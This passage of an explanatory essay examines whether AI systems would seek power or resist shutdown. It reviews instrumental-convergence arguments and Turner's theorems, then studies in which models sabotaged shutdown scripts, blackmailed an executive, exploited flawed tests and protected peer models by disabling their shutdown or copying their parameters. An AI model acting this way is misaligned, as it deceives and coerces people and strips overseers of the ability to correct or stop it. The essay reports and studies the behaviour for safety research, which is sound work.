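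Boudry doubts that the work has to be dangerous. A chess program cannot win if it is unplugged, but it does not resist being switched off one move before checkmate, because its goal covers only the moves in the game. He wants developers to give every AI goals that apply only while it is running and that people can change at any time. This would help if training reliably produced goals with those limits. Boudry also claims that today's language models are completely indifferent to being shut down, which is hard to reconcile with some recent tests.

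### Staying on and staying alive

The psychologist and neuroscientist Peter J. Marshall discusses those tests in a 2026 article for The Conversation, which Digi24 published in Romanian. Researchers gave AI models a series of simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer environment would shut down if they tried the next problem. In some runs, the environment shut down. In others, the models went on to the remaining problems after interfering with the shutdown script, for example by moving it, renaming it or replacing it with something harmless.

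In one experiment, the resistance disappeared when researchers told the model that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the task. In a much larger experiment, some resistance remained even after such an instruction, and Marshall says nobody knows why.

He does not think this shows a wish to survive. A rabbit running from a fox is trying to save itself, but even a resting rabbit is breathing, digesting, repairing tissue and fighting infection. It rebuilds the lining of its gut every few days from the food the lining absorbs. For a rabbit, staying alive consists of this activity, and death ends it irreversibly. A program does not produce the computer it runs on, and people can switch it off and on again. When a model disabled the script, it went back to the maths and did nothing further to maintain itself.

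Marshall also criticises the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who said that survival is the first thing practically any entity learns. Over many generations, natural selection spread traits that help rabbits survive, but no individual rabbit received an instruction to stay alive. Marshall argues that even if AI systems went through a similar process, that would not explain what continued operation means for one of them.

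Marshall's comparison is a good reason not to infer an animal's wish to live from a disabled script, but he also says that resistance to shutdown could be dangerous. An operator who cannot stop a system has the same problem whether it resists shutdown to survive or to finish its calculations.

### Why kindness is not automatic either

If intelligence alone does not produce greed, it does not produce kindness either. Zador and LeCun suggest that descendants of elephants might have seen intelligence as an aid to cooperation. But by their first premise, intelligence can help an animal cooperate only if the animal already has some reason to. So female elephants' willingness to live together peacefully needs an explanation as much as the males' fighting does.

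Yudkowsky and Soares reject several arguments that a superintelligence would be good because it was smart. One is that an intelligent mind would understand other people's pain and therefore care about it. But understanding pain is a capability, and a torturer may understand it very well. Another is that an AI would value fairness because cheats get a bad reputation and lose opportunities to trade. That gives a selfish AI a reason to be fair only while others are watching and it still needs them, whereas someone who values fairness for its own sake also returns extra change when the cashier hasn't noticed the mistake.

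## What the pursuit of any goal would bring

The coffee robot that keeps out of the way of trucks is an example of instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would share some intermediate goals, such as staying in operation. By the orthogonality thesis, a machine's intelligence reveals little about its final goal. But if the claim of instrumental convergence is true, Bostrom argues, forecasters who know almost nothing about that goal could still predict some of what the machine would try to do. He expects this to work better for more intelligent machines, because they are more likely to notice what would help them. But he thinks forecasters could predict only the intermediate goals, not how a very intelligent machine would pursue them, since it might use methods that nobody had thought of.

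### The intermediate goals

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives because they would be present unless designers counteracted them. A drive in this sense does not have to be a standing motive like hunger.

His main example is a chess-playing robot. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk about the paper, he predicts that unless its designers are very careful, the robot will resist anyone who tries to unplug it, because it cannot win games while off. He says it would also break into other computers to copy itself, and steal resources, like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". In a later version of the argument, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the robot looks for money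 to buy chess books and hire tutors.

Omohundro argues that an intelligent system takes whatever actions are most likely to achieve its goal, and that once it is powerful enough, those actions include changing its own software. A game-playing robot has a strong reason to look for changes that make it learn faster, because they would help it in every later game. But a change that accidentally altered its goal would do damage for just as long. So before it changes anything, the robot has reason to study how it works, state exactly what it is trying to achieve, and protect that statement from tampering.

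Omohundro also expects such a system to become rational in the economist's sense. It would act as if it gave every outcome a number, called its utility, and chose the action with the highest expected utility. An agent that doesn't can waste resources. Suppose someone prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. She could pay for one trip after another and end up where she started. Omohundro thinks a self-improving system would remove every such flaw, unless the repair took too many resources. Bostrom is more doubtful, because a flaw does little harm to an agent that never meets anyone who would exploit it.

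Bostrom's own list has five intermediate goals, and each depends on some assumptions.

| Intermediate goal | Why it helps | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in operation | The agent can keep working towards its final goal | The final goal extends into the future, and a copy or successor would not do the job equally well |
| Keeping the same final goal | A future version with another goal would stop working for this one | The agent gains nothing from changing, such as other agents' trust |
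| Becoming more intelligent | Better decisions make success more likely | The improvement is worth its cost, and the agent cannot simply rely on expert advice |
| Better technology | The same inputs produce more of what the agent wants | The benefits exceed the costs of developing the technology and learning to use it |
| More resources | Almost any physical project needs matter, energy, space and time | The agent can obtain and use them cheaply, and rivals have not already taken them |

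These assumptions can fail. A sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life, and then digests part of its brain. Bostrom uses this example to show that intelligence is worth having only while its benefits outweigh the resources it uses.

An agent may also have reason to change its final goal. Omohundro describes a case, credited to Carl Shulman, in which an agent makes itself value revenge for its own sake, even when revenge harms it, and lets its opponents see the change. This makes its threats believable, so its opponents may leave it alone. Calculation would have led the agent to adopt something very like a human motive. Bostrom describes a friendlier version, in which an agent makes itself value keeping its promises so that others will trade with it.

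People often gather far more resources than they need because wealth brings status. Bostrom thinks a machine with no use for status would not necessarily stop early. Even if it cared only about what happened on one planet, it could use resources from elsewhere to compute better plans and build stronger defences. If it could launch a single probe that built copies of itself, expansion would take so little effort that even a small benefit would justify it. The machine might have no reason to expand if it lacked such technology or had equally powerful rivals.

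### A theorem about keeping options open

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized part of this argument mathematically. They consider an agent that moves between states and receives a reward in each. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and an optimal policy is one that no other policy beats.

Suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or enter a room with three doors, each leading to a different state that it can never leave. The agent maximises its average reward over the long run, so only the state where it ends up matters. If the rewards for shutdown and the three other end states are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each of the four is equally likely to be the largest. Staying on is therefore optimal three times in four.

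The agent in this example usually avoids shutdown because shutdown is only one of four possible outcomes, not because the agent was given a wish to survive. If there were 99 doors, shutdown would be the best outcome only one time in a hundred.

Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a state as how well it could do from there, averaged over the rewards it might have:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)]

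Here V(s, γ) is the total reward the agent would collect by acting optimally from state s, and R(s) is the reward for already being in s, which the agent can no longer affect. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on a reward that comes one step later, and E is the average over possible reward functions. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the agent's power is 50 at shutdown, which is the average of a single draw, and 75 in the room, which is the average of the largest of three draws.

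The theorem does not require rewards to be drawn at random. It compares the different ways of assigning a fixed set of rewards to states. For example, if shutdown is worth 9 and the other three end states are worth 3, 2 and 1, an agent would choose shutdown. But shutdown gets the 9 in only six of the 24 ways to assign the four numbers. In the other 18, staying on is better. Turner and colleagues proved that if the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, the first action is at least as good as the second in at least half of the assignments. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli raised this to at least three-quarters for a small environment like the one above. They suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

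The result about shutdown depends on several conditions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and the agent always knows which state it is in.
- The agent's policy is optimal.
- Shutdown is a state that the agent can never leave.
- The agent can reach other end states, and shutdown cannot lead to any of them.
- The agent maximises long-run average reward, so it is extremely patient.

An agent's patience greatly affects how often it chooses shutdown. An agent that cared only about the next step would compare the reward at shutdown with the reward for entering the room. If both rewards came from the same distribution, each would be equally likely to be larger, and the agent would choose shutdown half the time.

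An optimal agent does not always seek power. Turner and colleagues describe an environment where the action leading to the more powerful state is optimal for only a third of reward functions, because that state is a detour for most goals.

Training rarely produces optimal policies. An optimal policy would buy the winning lottery ticket, even though no one knows which ticket will win. Turner and colleagues make the same point with an agent that has an astronomical number of actions, only two of which lead to a particular pair of end states. An optimal agent would count those states among its options. A real agent would almost certainly never find them, so it might do better on a branch with fewer outcomes that were easier to reach. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a thesis that includes the original result, extends the theory to learned policies.

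Developers also try to choose good rewards instead of shuffling them at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but they think it may be hard to find rewards that do not encourage harmful power-seeking. They also say they have not proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power. The theorem is best read as a starting estimate for someone who knows nothing about the agent's rewards, and anyone who knows how developers trained a system has more information than that.

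### A reserve without a fear of scarcity

An agent that stockpiles supplies looks as if it fears running out, but a reserve can come from arithmetic alone. Suppose a task needs one unit of some material every day for ten days. On any day, there is a 0.1 probability that the delivery fails, whatever happened on the other days, and the agent then has to use a unit from its reserve. A reserve of r units is enough if no more than r deliveries fail. The probability of exactly k failures is

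P(k) = C(10, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(10 − k)

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of ten. Adding these up gives the following figures.

| Units in reserve | Probability that the reserve is enough | Gain from the last unit (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.9% | – |
| 1 | 73.6% | 38.7 |
| 2 | 93.0% | 19.4 |
| 3 | 98.7% | 5.7 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 1.1 |
| 5 | 99.99% | 0.15 |

The agent should stop buying units when the next one costs more than it is worth. Suppose finishing the task is worth 100 and each unit costs 2. The third unit raises the chance of success by 5.7 percentage points, so it is worth 5.7 and the agent should buy it. The fourth is worth only 1.1, so the agent should stop at three. If units cost 1 each, it should stop at four. Even if units were free, an eleventh would be useless, because no more than ten deliveries can fail.

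An agent that calculates its reserve also adjusts it when the facts change. If deliveries become completely reliable, it no longer needs a reserve. With three days left, one unit is enough 97.2% of the time and two are enough 99.9% of the time, so an agent that still had four could give two away at almost no risk. A famine survivor who keeps a full cupboard for life does not adjust. One could test whether an AI system had anything like a fear of scarcity by making its supply safer and seeing whether it stopped hoarding.

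A longer task requires a larger reserve. An agent that keeps three units for the ten-day task would need 17 for a 100-day task and just over 120 for a 1,000-day task to be about as safe. If the task has no end, every finite reserve will eventually run out, so one more unit always gives the agent some extra time. The agent then stops adding to its reserve only when the drawbacks of getting another unit become too great. The same is true if its goal is to make as much of something as possible and each unit lets it make more. This behaviour could look like greed, although it would come from a goal with no upper limit.

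But limiting a goal may not be enough. Bostrom imagines an agent that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use spare resources to count them repeatedly. Each count is less useful than the one before, but if counting has no downside for the agent and it has nothing better to do, it will continue. Similarly, an agent in the ten-day task that has ten units in store could start hiring guards for the storeroom. To make either agent stop, designers would have to penalize the extra effort or specify what level of certainty is good enough.

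### From useful to catastrophic

People who fear an AI takeover need to show much more than that power is useful. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) points out that an agent may not pursue everything that would help with its goals, and may pursue something without being willing to sacrifice everything else for it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people want some money, but very few want to rule the world. Anyone predicting a catastrophe must show that many AI agents would seek so much power that humanity would permanently lose control if they succeeded.

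Omohundro's chess robot steals because it cares only about chess, while Thorstad refrains from robbing banks because he cares about several things. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether an AGI's goals would include anything that weighed heavily against harming people. Small errors in those goals need not be dangerous, as in Thorstad's example of a system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea.

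He is fairly optimistic that large errors are avoidable, partly because language models understand moral instructions so well. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give every living person a tumour to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model can recognise what is wrong with the plan, but it is much weaker evidence about what an agent would do if its task rewarded a harmful shortcut.

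Thorstad also discusses "Instrumental Divergence", in which, he reports, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow places three constraints on what we may assume about an artificial agent's desires and finds that few convergent goals remain. A superintelligent agent might still tend to keep its options open, but disempowering people could close off options, for example by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with. An agent that tends to preserve its options also need not tend to make them as secure as possible. Gallow concludes that we can't show that an agent would seek power in a worrying way without assuming more about what it wants.

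Thorstad's main objections to the theorem of Turner and colleagues concern how it counts outcomes. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. In the example with three doors, suppose that shutdown offered a choice among seven such states, making ten end states in total. If their rewards all came from the same distribution, one of the seven would be best seven times in ten. By the reasoning used to predict resistance to shutdown, most agents would then go to Dreamland voluntarily.

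If that prediction is right, developers have an easy way to make an AI harmless. It seems more likely to be wrong, because a sensible agent would treat all seven states as much the same and would not give each a separate chance to be the best. But then the original count needs a similar justification, since three doors make staying on three times as promising only if what lies behind them differs in ways that matter to the agent. The states an agent could bring about by staying on often do differ in this way if it has a goal in the outside world, but they may not if it cares about something else.

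Thorstad's other objection is that an agent acts on the rewards it has, not shuffled versions of them. He values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. If those numbers were swapped, he would rob her, but it does not follow that he nearly became a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would increase the number of shuffles that favour crime without making him more likely to commit one. How close he came to being a robber depends on which values his upbringing could easily have given him. For an AI system, it depends on which goals its training could easily have produced, and Turner and colleagues' model does not include training.

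This objection weakens the theorem as a forecast, but it does not refute the older, informal argument. An agent that actually has a long-term goal, and nothing that weighs against it, has a reason to keep operating, however it acquired the goal.

### Goals that end

Boudry attacks that informal argument in his Human Progress essay. He thinks the word "goal" misleads people. Evolution gave animals goals that apply everywhere and all the time, because an animal that stopped trying to stay alive would soon stop reproducing. He sees no reason why longer or more complex objectives would turn a chess program's narrow goal into a constant concern with survival. He also argues that a machine that sacrificed everything for a cup of coffee would be stupid by most standards.

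Boudry's chess program, which does not resist being switched off, differs from Omohundro's robot. An ordinary chess program evaluates only board positions, and none of its moves affects its power supply. Omohundro's robot has the goal of winning games over a long future, has a model of the world that includes its plug, and can act to protect that plug. Boudry's example shows that a machine can play superbly without those features, but not what would happen if designers added them.

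Besides limiting an AI's goals to the time it is running and letting people change them, Boudry suggests reducing its reward to zero if it resists shutdown. But suppose an agent gets 10 for finishing its task and 0 if someone shuts it down first. If it resists, it has a 50% chance of going undetected and finishing the task, and otherwise gets 0. Resisting is worth 5 on average and allowing the shutdown is worth 0, so the penalty does not deter it. The designers would have to make the penalty much worse than zero, detect resistance more reliably, or reward the agent for allowing the shutdown at least as much as it could expect to get from resisting.

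Boudry's conditions are harder to meet when tasks are long or open-ended. An agent that answers one question has almost no reason to avoid being switched off afterwards, but one that has to keep a company's computers working for a year has a reason to avoid interruptions throughout that year. It may also have to overcome many obstacles without asking for help. A goal such as "make this business grow" has no end date. Adding a time limit shortens the period in which staying on is useful, but the agent still has a reason to stay on during that period.

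Such an agent may also start processes that continue after it shuts down. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro suggests that a system could protect its goal by making copies of itself, or other agents that work for it, and spreading them out. An agent that accepts shutdown could still leave them running. The condition "only while you are running" would therefore have to cover everything the agent starts.

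None of this rules out Boudry's proposal. An agent that gives further instructions priority over its task can work for a year and still stop when someone tells it to. But on a long task, it has to keep that priority even when much of the work is unfinished, and in situations the developers did not foresee.

### Whether more capable systems pursue goals more consistently

Boudry also calls today's AI agents "a hot mess", too erratic and incoherent for their behaviour to reflect any stable aim. If that continued, they might be dangerous as a careless driver is, but they would be bad at carrying out a plot. Both the worries about convergence and many of the replies to them assume that an agent keeps a goal long enough to plan around it.

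In 2023, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein suggested that as entities become more intelligent, their behaviour tends to become less coherent and harder to explain by a single goal. Omohundro had predicted that intelligent systems would instead find and remove their inconsistencies.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) offers a way to measure this by dividing a model's errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

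Bias is the part of the error that is the same every time, and variance is the part that changes between attempts. For example, two robots might each try to put a cup on a mark. The first always puts it 3 centimetres too far to the right. The second also misses by 3 centimetres, but to the left half the time and to the right the other half. Both have an average squared error of 9, but the first robot's error is all bias and the second's is all variance. The first robot looks as if it is aiming at a different spot. Failures from bias resemble the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, whereas failures from variance are more like industrial accidents.

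The researchers define a model's incoherence as the share of its error that comes from variance. In an artificial environment, they found that this share grew as models got larger. This is evidence, at least in that environment, against the idea that scale alone makes AI systems single-minded.

However, because incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, it can rise even when variance and systematic error both fall. If a small model has a squared bias of 60 and a variance of 40, and a large model has 5 and 15, incoherence rises from 40% to 75%, although the large model has much less of both kinds of error. The measure also depends on what counts as an error. If a system reaches the same goal by a different route each time, scoring its routes would make it seem erratic even though its results are consistent.

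Researchers can also look for circular preferences, like those of the traveller between Memphis, New York and Chicago, by asking a model to choose between many pairs of outcomes and checking whether its answers fit a single ranking. The test needs more than a few outcomes. With three outcomes, only two of the eight possible sets of answers are circular, so a model that answered at random would seem consistent three times in four. With ten outcomes, random answers would fit a single ranking only about once in ten million tries.

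Consistent answers can also come from a trivial habit. If a model always picks the option it sees first, and the researcher always lists the options alphabetically, its choices will form a perfect alphabetical ranking. Reversing the order would expose the habit. Even a ranking that passes such checks would not establish that the model acts on the same preferences when it isn't asked to choose, or that it would make plans to satisfy them.

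Some kinds of consistency can also be expected to increase, because developers who want agents to finish long tasks have to make them keep to an aim. An agent with a 1% chance of losing track of its aim at each step has only about a 37% chance of keeping to it for 100 steps. To raise that to 90%, developers would have to reduce the chance of losing track at each step to about 0.1%. An agent that can keep to its task for months could also keep to a plan to avoid interruption, if its goals gave it a reason to make one.

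## What learning from human text brings

An agent may keep a reserve because it has worked out that supplies could run short, or simply because people in its position usually do. Much of the text that language models learn from is about what people want and fear, so the models could pick up human motives that serve none of their own goals.

### How a model learns motives from text

To predict what a person will say or do next, a model needs some idea of what that person wants. In an example from *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had only been pretrained completed a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a senior job. David secretly wants the job too, so he writes her a lukewarm reference. A model needs to represent ambition to write such a story well.

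Marks and colleagues compare a pretrained model to an author who can write many characters, including real people, fictional heroes and AI systems. Post-training then develops one character, the Assistant, and chatbot users mostly talk to it.

On this view, each training example is evidence about what kind of character the Assistant is. In the strictest version, which Marks and colleagues think is probably too strong, the model updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

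P(character | reply) = P(reply | character) × P(character) / P(reply)

Suppose a model starts with a 90% probability that the Assistant is modest and a 10% probability that it is a braggart. A modest character boasts in 5% of its replies and a braggart in 50%. If developers reward one boastful reply, the probability of a braggart rises to 53%, and if they reward a second, it rises to 92%. In human writing, braggarts also tend to envy their rivals, so the Assistant might become envious although nobody trained it to be. Marks and colleagues give the same kind of explanation for emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow flawed task leads to broad harmful behaviour.

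Language models sometimes write as if they were human. When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a vending machine business, told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person and was wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning got worse when it did, so developers are unlikely to have rewarded the panic.

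Models also reproduce ideas from stories about machines. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a line about hiding a secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips. Making paperclips is the standard goal of a dangerous AI in stories and thought experiments, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training had encouraged it.

Studies of models' internal activity give more direct support. Marks and colleagues describe work by Lu and others, who found a pattern of activity that distinguishes the Assistant from other characters. This pattern already exists before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful people.

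### Emotions inside a model

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, tested whether representations of emotions affect what a model does. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they measured the average activity in the network as it processed the stories, and calculated

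emotion vector = average activity for that emotion − average activity across all the emotions

They also removed patterns unrelated to emotion. The resulting vectors respond to the meaning of a text as well as to its words. For example, a message from someone who has no job, no savings and an eviction notice activates the "desperate" vector, although the message never uses that word.

The researchers could also add a vector to the network's activity, or subtract it, while the model was working. In one scenario, the model played an AI assistant at a company. It learned from emails that another system would soon replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. The changes in the table were about 5% of the normal size of the activity.

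| Change to the network's activity | Share of runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| More "desperate" | 72% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% |
| Less "calm" | 66% |

The scenario was the same each time, so the differences came from the vectors. Adding either the "happy" or the "sad" vector made blackmail less common, so a bad mood in general did not cause it. A little anger made blackmail more common. With a lot of anger, the model tended to reveal the affair to the whole company and so lose its leverage, much as a furious person might.

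The vectors also influenced how often the model cheated. On a programming task with a speed requirement that no honest solution could meet, it exploited a flaw in the tests in 30% of runs. This rose to all runs when "desperate" activity was increased and fell to none when it was reduced. In the example Sofroniew and colleagues published, the model's writing showed no clear sign of emotion even with the increased activity, so someone who read only its written reasoning would have missed the cause.

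These findings are strong evidence that concepts learned from human text can drive behaviour, at least in this model. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that they are not evidence that the model feels anything. Unlike human hunger, which depends on the state of the body, an emotion vector responds to whatever emotion matters at that point in the text, which may belong to the user or to a character in a story. The researchers found no lasting activity that represented the Assistant's own mood, although the model could keep track of that mood by looking back at earlier parts of the conversation.

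### Threats to a model and to its peers

Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment* had found similar behaviour in models from many companies. In simulated scenarios, the models faced conflicting goals or a threat to their continued operation. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (Sornette, Lera and Wu, 2026) reports that many resorted to blackmail, corporate espionage or other harmful strategies, even when they acknowledged the ethical objections.

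The wording of the prompts may explain much of this. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that Google DeepMind traced earlier findings of this kind largely to prompts that stressed the importance of achieving the model's goal. Without such language, which companies almost never use in real prompts, the risk that a model would scheme to preserve itself fell to almost nothing.

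That result suggests the models were pursuing a goal rather than expressing a fear of death. But models have also protected other models when the prompts did not stress any goal. Researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz, led by Dawn Song, tested seven models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and three Chinese companies. At a fictional company, each model had to evaluate another AI system or manage the server that held that system's files. If the model did its job properly, the other system would be shut down.

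Nobody asked the models to prevent a peer's shutdown, but all seven did so at significant rates. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a peer it had worked well with in 99.7% of trials. Gemini 3 Pro moved a peer's parameters to another server in up to 97% of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually refused the task openly, calling it unethical and arguing that its peer deserved an appeal. The models also protected uncooperative peers, though less often.

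A peer's presence also affected how often models disabled their own shutdown. Gemini 3 Pro did so in 31% of trials with a peer and 1% without one. Gemini 3 Flash's written reasoning expressed concern that its shutdown would leave the peer without a partner.

Instrumental convergence does not explain this well, because saving the peer did not help the model with its task and usually meant doing the task badly. Loyalty to a colleague is common in human writing, so imitation is a more natural explanation. Song's team also suggests that safety training may have given the models too broad an idea of harm, or that the models may have a genuine motive to preserve others. Kahn points out that Anthropic promises, in its written principles for Claude, to try to preserve old models' parameters. Claude could have learned from this that deleting a model is bad.

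*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication, confirmed that models protect their peers and generally do more for those they trust. Its rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but some of those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Song's team had also got different results when it retested Gemini 3 Flash, possibly because Google had changed the model.

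The replication also compared five models from the Qwen3.5 family, ranging from 2 billion to 397 billion parameters. Smaller models tended to protect their peers more, although the trend was uneven. This is evidence against the idea that the behaviour grows with intelligence, but smaller models may have learned less from safety training or been worse at recognising a test.

### Agents that run short of energy

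In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put language models in a simulated grid world based on Sugarscape, a classic simulation of agents competing for food. Each agent used 2 units of energy to move or 1 to stay still, and died when its energy reached zero. Agents could gather energy, share it, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. The prompt described the world and the possible actions but did not tell the agents to survive.

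In the harshest test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no source of more. Another test ordered an agent to fetch treasure through a zone of lethal poison. The table shows how often each model attacked the other agent, how often it attacked when the prompt called the situation a game, and how often it obeyed the order to cross the poison.

| Model | Attacked | Attacked in a "game" | Crossed the poison |
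|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 83% |

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that pretraining gives models habits that favour survival. GPT-4o fits this conclusion, because it usually attacked and usually refused to enter the poison. But Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked half the time and always walked into the poison. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually avoided the poison, but gave away energy in 83% of the two-agent trials. A model with a survival drive should favour its own survival in both tests, unless something else outweighs that drive, such as concern for the other agent.

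Refusing the poison may not show a wish to live either. Models that obeyed got only about half as far as they did on a safe path, presumably because they died. So an agent that cared only about the treasure could also have refused, just as the coffee robot avoids trucks in order to deliver the coffee.

The samples seem to be very small. All the percentages fit six trials per condition, so GPT-4o probably attacked in five of six normal trials and one of six "game" trials. If six attacks were distributed at random among the twelve trials, a split at least that uneven between the two conditions would happen about 8% of the time.

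GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 come from the same company and presumably learned from much of the same text, yet one usually attacked and the other never did. If that difference is real, human text alone does not determine the behaviour. Post-training may determine which learned habits a model shows.

The experiments with plentiful energy are more informative about fear of scarcity. Once they had enough, agents based on GPT-4.1-mini mostly stayed where they were. GPT-4o agents kept exploring, which could be restlessness or just a habit of moving. Some GPT-4o-mini agents didn't reproduce until they had much more than the 150 units of energy required. That might be caution, but the researchers did not test whether these agents would stop saving energy if their supply became more secure.

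Larger simulations are more lifelike but harder to interpret. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* describes Emergence World, a platform on which the company Emergence runs agents for weeks or months. The agents share resources in more than 40 virtual environments and receive live news and weather. Some of them turned to crime, which the company says happened because they had time to develop distinct personalities. But an agent might also steal because it is short of something, because its neighbours steal, or because it is imitating stories about struggling towns, which often include a thief. Researchers would have to vary these factors one at a time to separate their effects.

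### Gambling

*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) reports on six models that played a simulated slot machine. All six went bankrupt more often when they could choose the size of their bets than when the bets were fixed. The increase was largest for LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta.

Models that choose their own bets could go bankrupt more often partly because they can bet larger amounts. A player who has 100 and must bet 10 each time can play at least ten rounds, while one who chooses the bet can lose everything in the first. A higher bankruptcy rate therefore shows that the models sometimes bet more than the fixed amount, but it doesn't explain why they do.

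The researchers therefore measured what share of its balance each model risked after a loss, and how often it bet at least half of what it had left. The first measure can also mislead. If a model's balance falls from 100 to 50 and it keeps betting 10, the share at risk doubles from 10% to 20%. To correct for this, they also examined runs of consecutive results. They searched the models' written reasoning for false beliefs about patterns and for talk of winning back losses, and repeated the study with a set of losing investments.

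This is stronger evidence of gambling-like behaviour than the bankruptcies alone, but such behaviour is not the same as an appetite for gambling. The researchers use "addiction-like" to describe a pattern of behaviour, not to claim that a model has cravings. Someone addicted to gambling also looks for chances to gamble when there are other things to do. To test for such a drive, researchers could give a model an ordinary job with a casino available on the side and see whether it kept leaving the job to play.

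### Whether the models are acting out a story

An AI learns that it is about to be replaced and that the man responsible has a secret. In a thriller, blackmail would be a predictable next step, and a system trained to predict text can predict it too. On one reading, the model blackmails him because it is continuing the story, and it need not want to survive. This reading is consistent with the view of sceptics such as Boudry, who holds that language models are indifferent to being shut down.

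People can also add a plot when they retell an experiment. Amanda Gefter, in Quanta Magazine, discusses a story that Harari told on television. In his version, GPT-4 could not solve a CAPTCHA, so it hired a worker through TaskRabbit and claimed to have a vision impairment. Harari presented this as proof that AI can already manipulate people. Gefter, citing transcripts of the experiment, calls his account "wildly misleading".

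Sornette and colleagues also think the behaviour comes from text, but from the way people treat one another in it rather than from its plots. They use the anthropologist Alan Fiske's theory that people relate to each other in four basic ways: by sharing freely, by rank, by taking equal turns, and by price. Blackmail combines rank and price, because the blackmailer uses power over the victim and names a price for silence. Sornette and colleagues place blackmail on a continuum with ultimatums, unequal treaties and take-it-or-leave-it contracts.

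Most human writing is about ordinary cooperation, so models trained on it are likely to be helpful by default. Training on human feedback strengthens this tendency without removing others learned from the same text. When the stakes are high, power is unequal and there are few ways out, a model may resort to coercion, because people often do.

These two explanations make different predictions. If models are continuing a story, dramatic details such as the affair or the countdown to the shutdown should matter. If they have learned patterns of bargaining, the same imbalance of power should lead to coercion even in a dull exchange about an unpaid invoice. Sornette and colleagues report no experiment that compares the two. Their theory also has to explain why Claude chose blackmail in only 22% of runs, when many people in human writing accept bad news or resign.

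Song argues that the practical implications are the same whatever the mechanism. An agent with an email account can send a threat that would be harmless in a novel. An actor knows when they are performing, but a language model receives both its tests and its real work as text and may not be able to tell them apart. Her team repeated part of its study with software that companies use to run agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still often moved its peer's parameters to another server, though the scenario was still invented.

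This is a good answer to anyone who thinks role-play is harmless, but it is less helpful to forecasters, who need to know which situations will bring out the behaviour. The behaviour should be rare in ordinary office work if it depends on dramatic details, but removing those details will not stop it if it comes from a persistent motive.

It is also unclear whether the Assistant is the only thing in a model that could have goals. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. At one end, the model has no goals and only runs the character, as an operating system runs a program. At the other, it has alien goals of its own, which the character masks. In between, the model might have a simple mechanism that switches between characters, for example to keep users talking. The model would then pursue a goal that none of the characters had.

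In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a user's message about a coin toss. Heads meant a probability question, which the model likes, and tails meant a harmful task, which it strongly dislikes. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many variations, the version without post-training typically gave heads and tails about equal probability. The model was writing the user's message, so the Assistant's preferences had spread beyond the Assistant's own turns.

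Marks and colleagues are unsure whether their account will hold for future systems. Networks have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without human examples, so training by reward can produce goal pursuit that does not come from human characters. As developers do more of this training, models may become less like people. If the account holds, dangerous behaviour should come from familiar human traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment.

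### Changing the story but not the task

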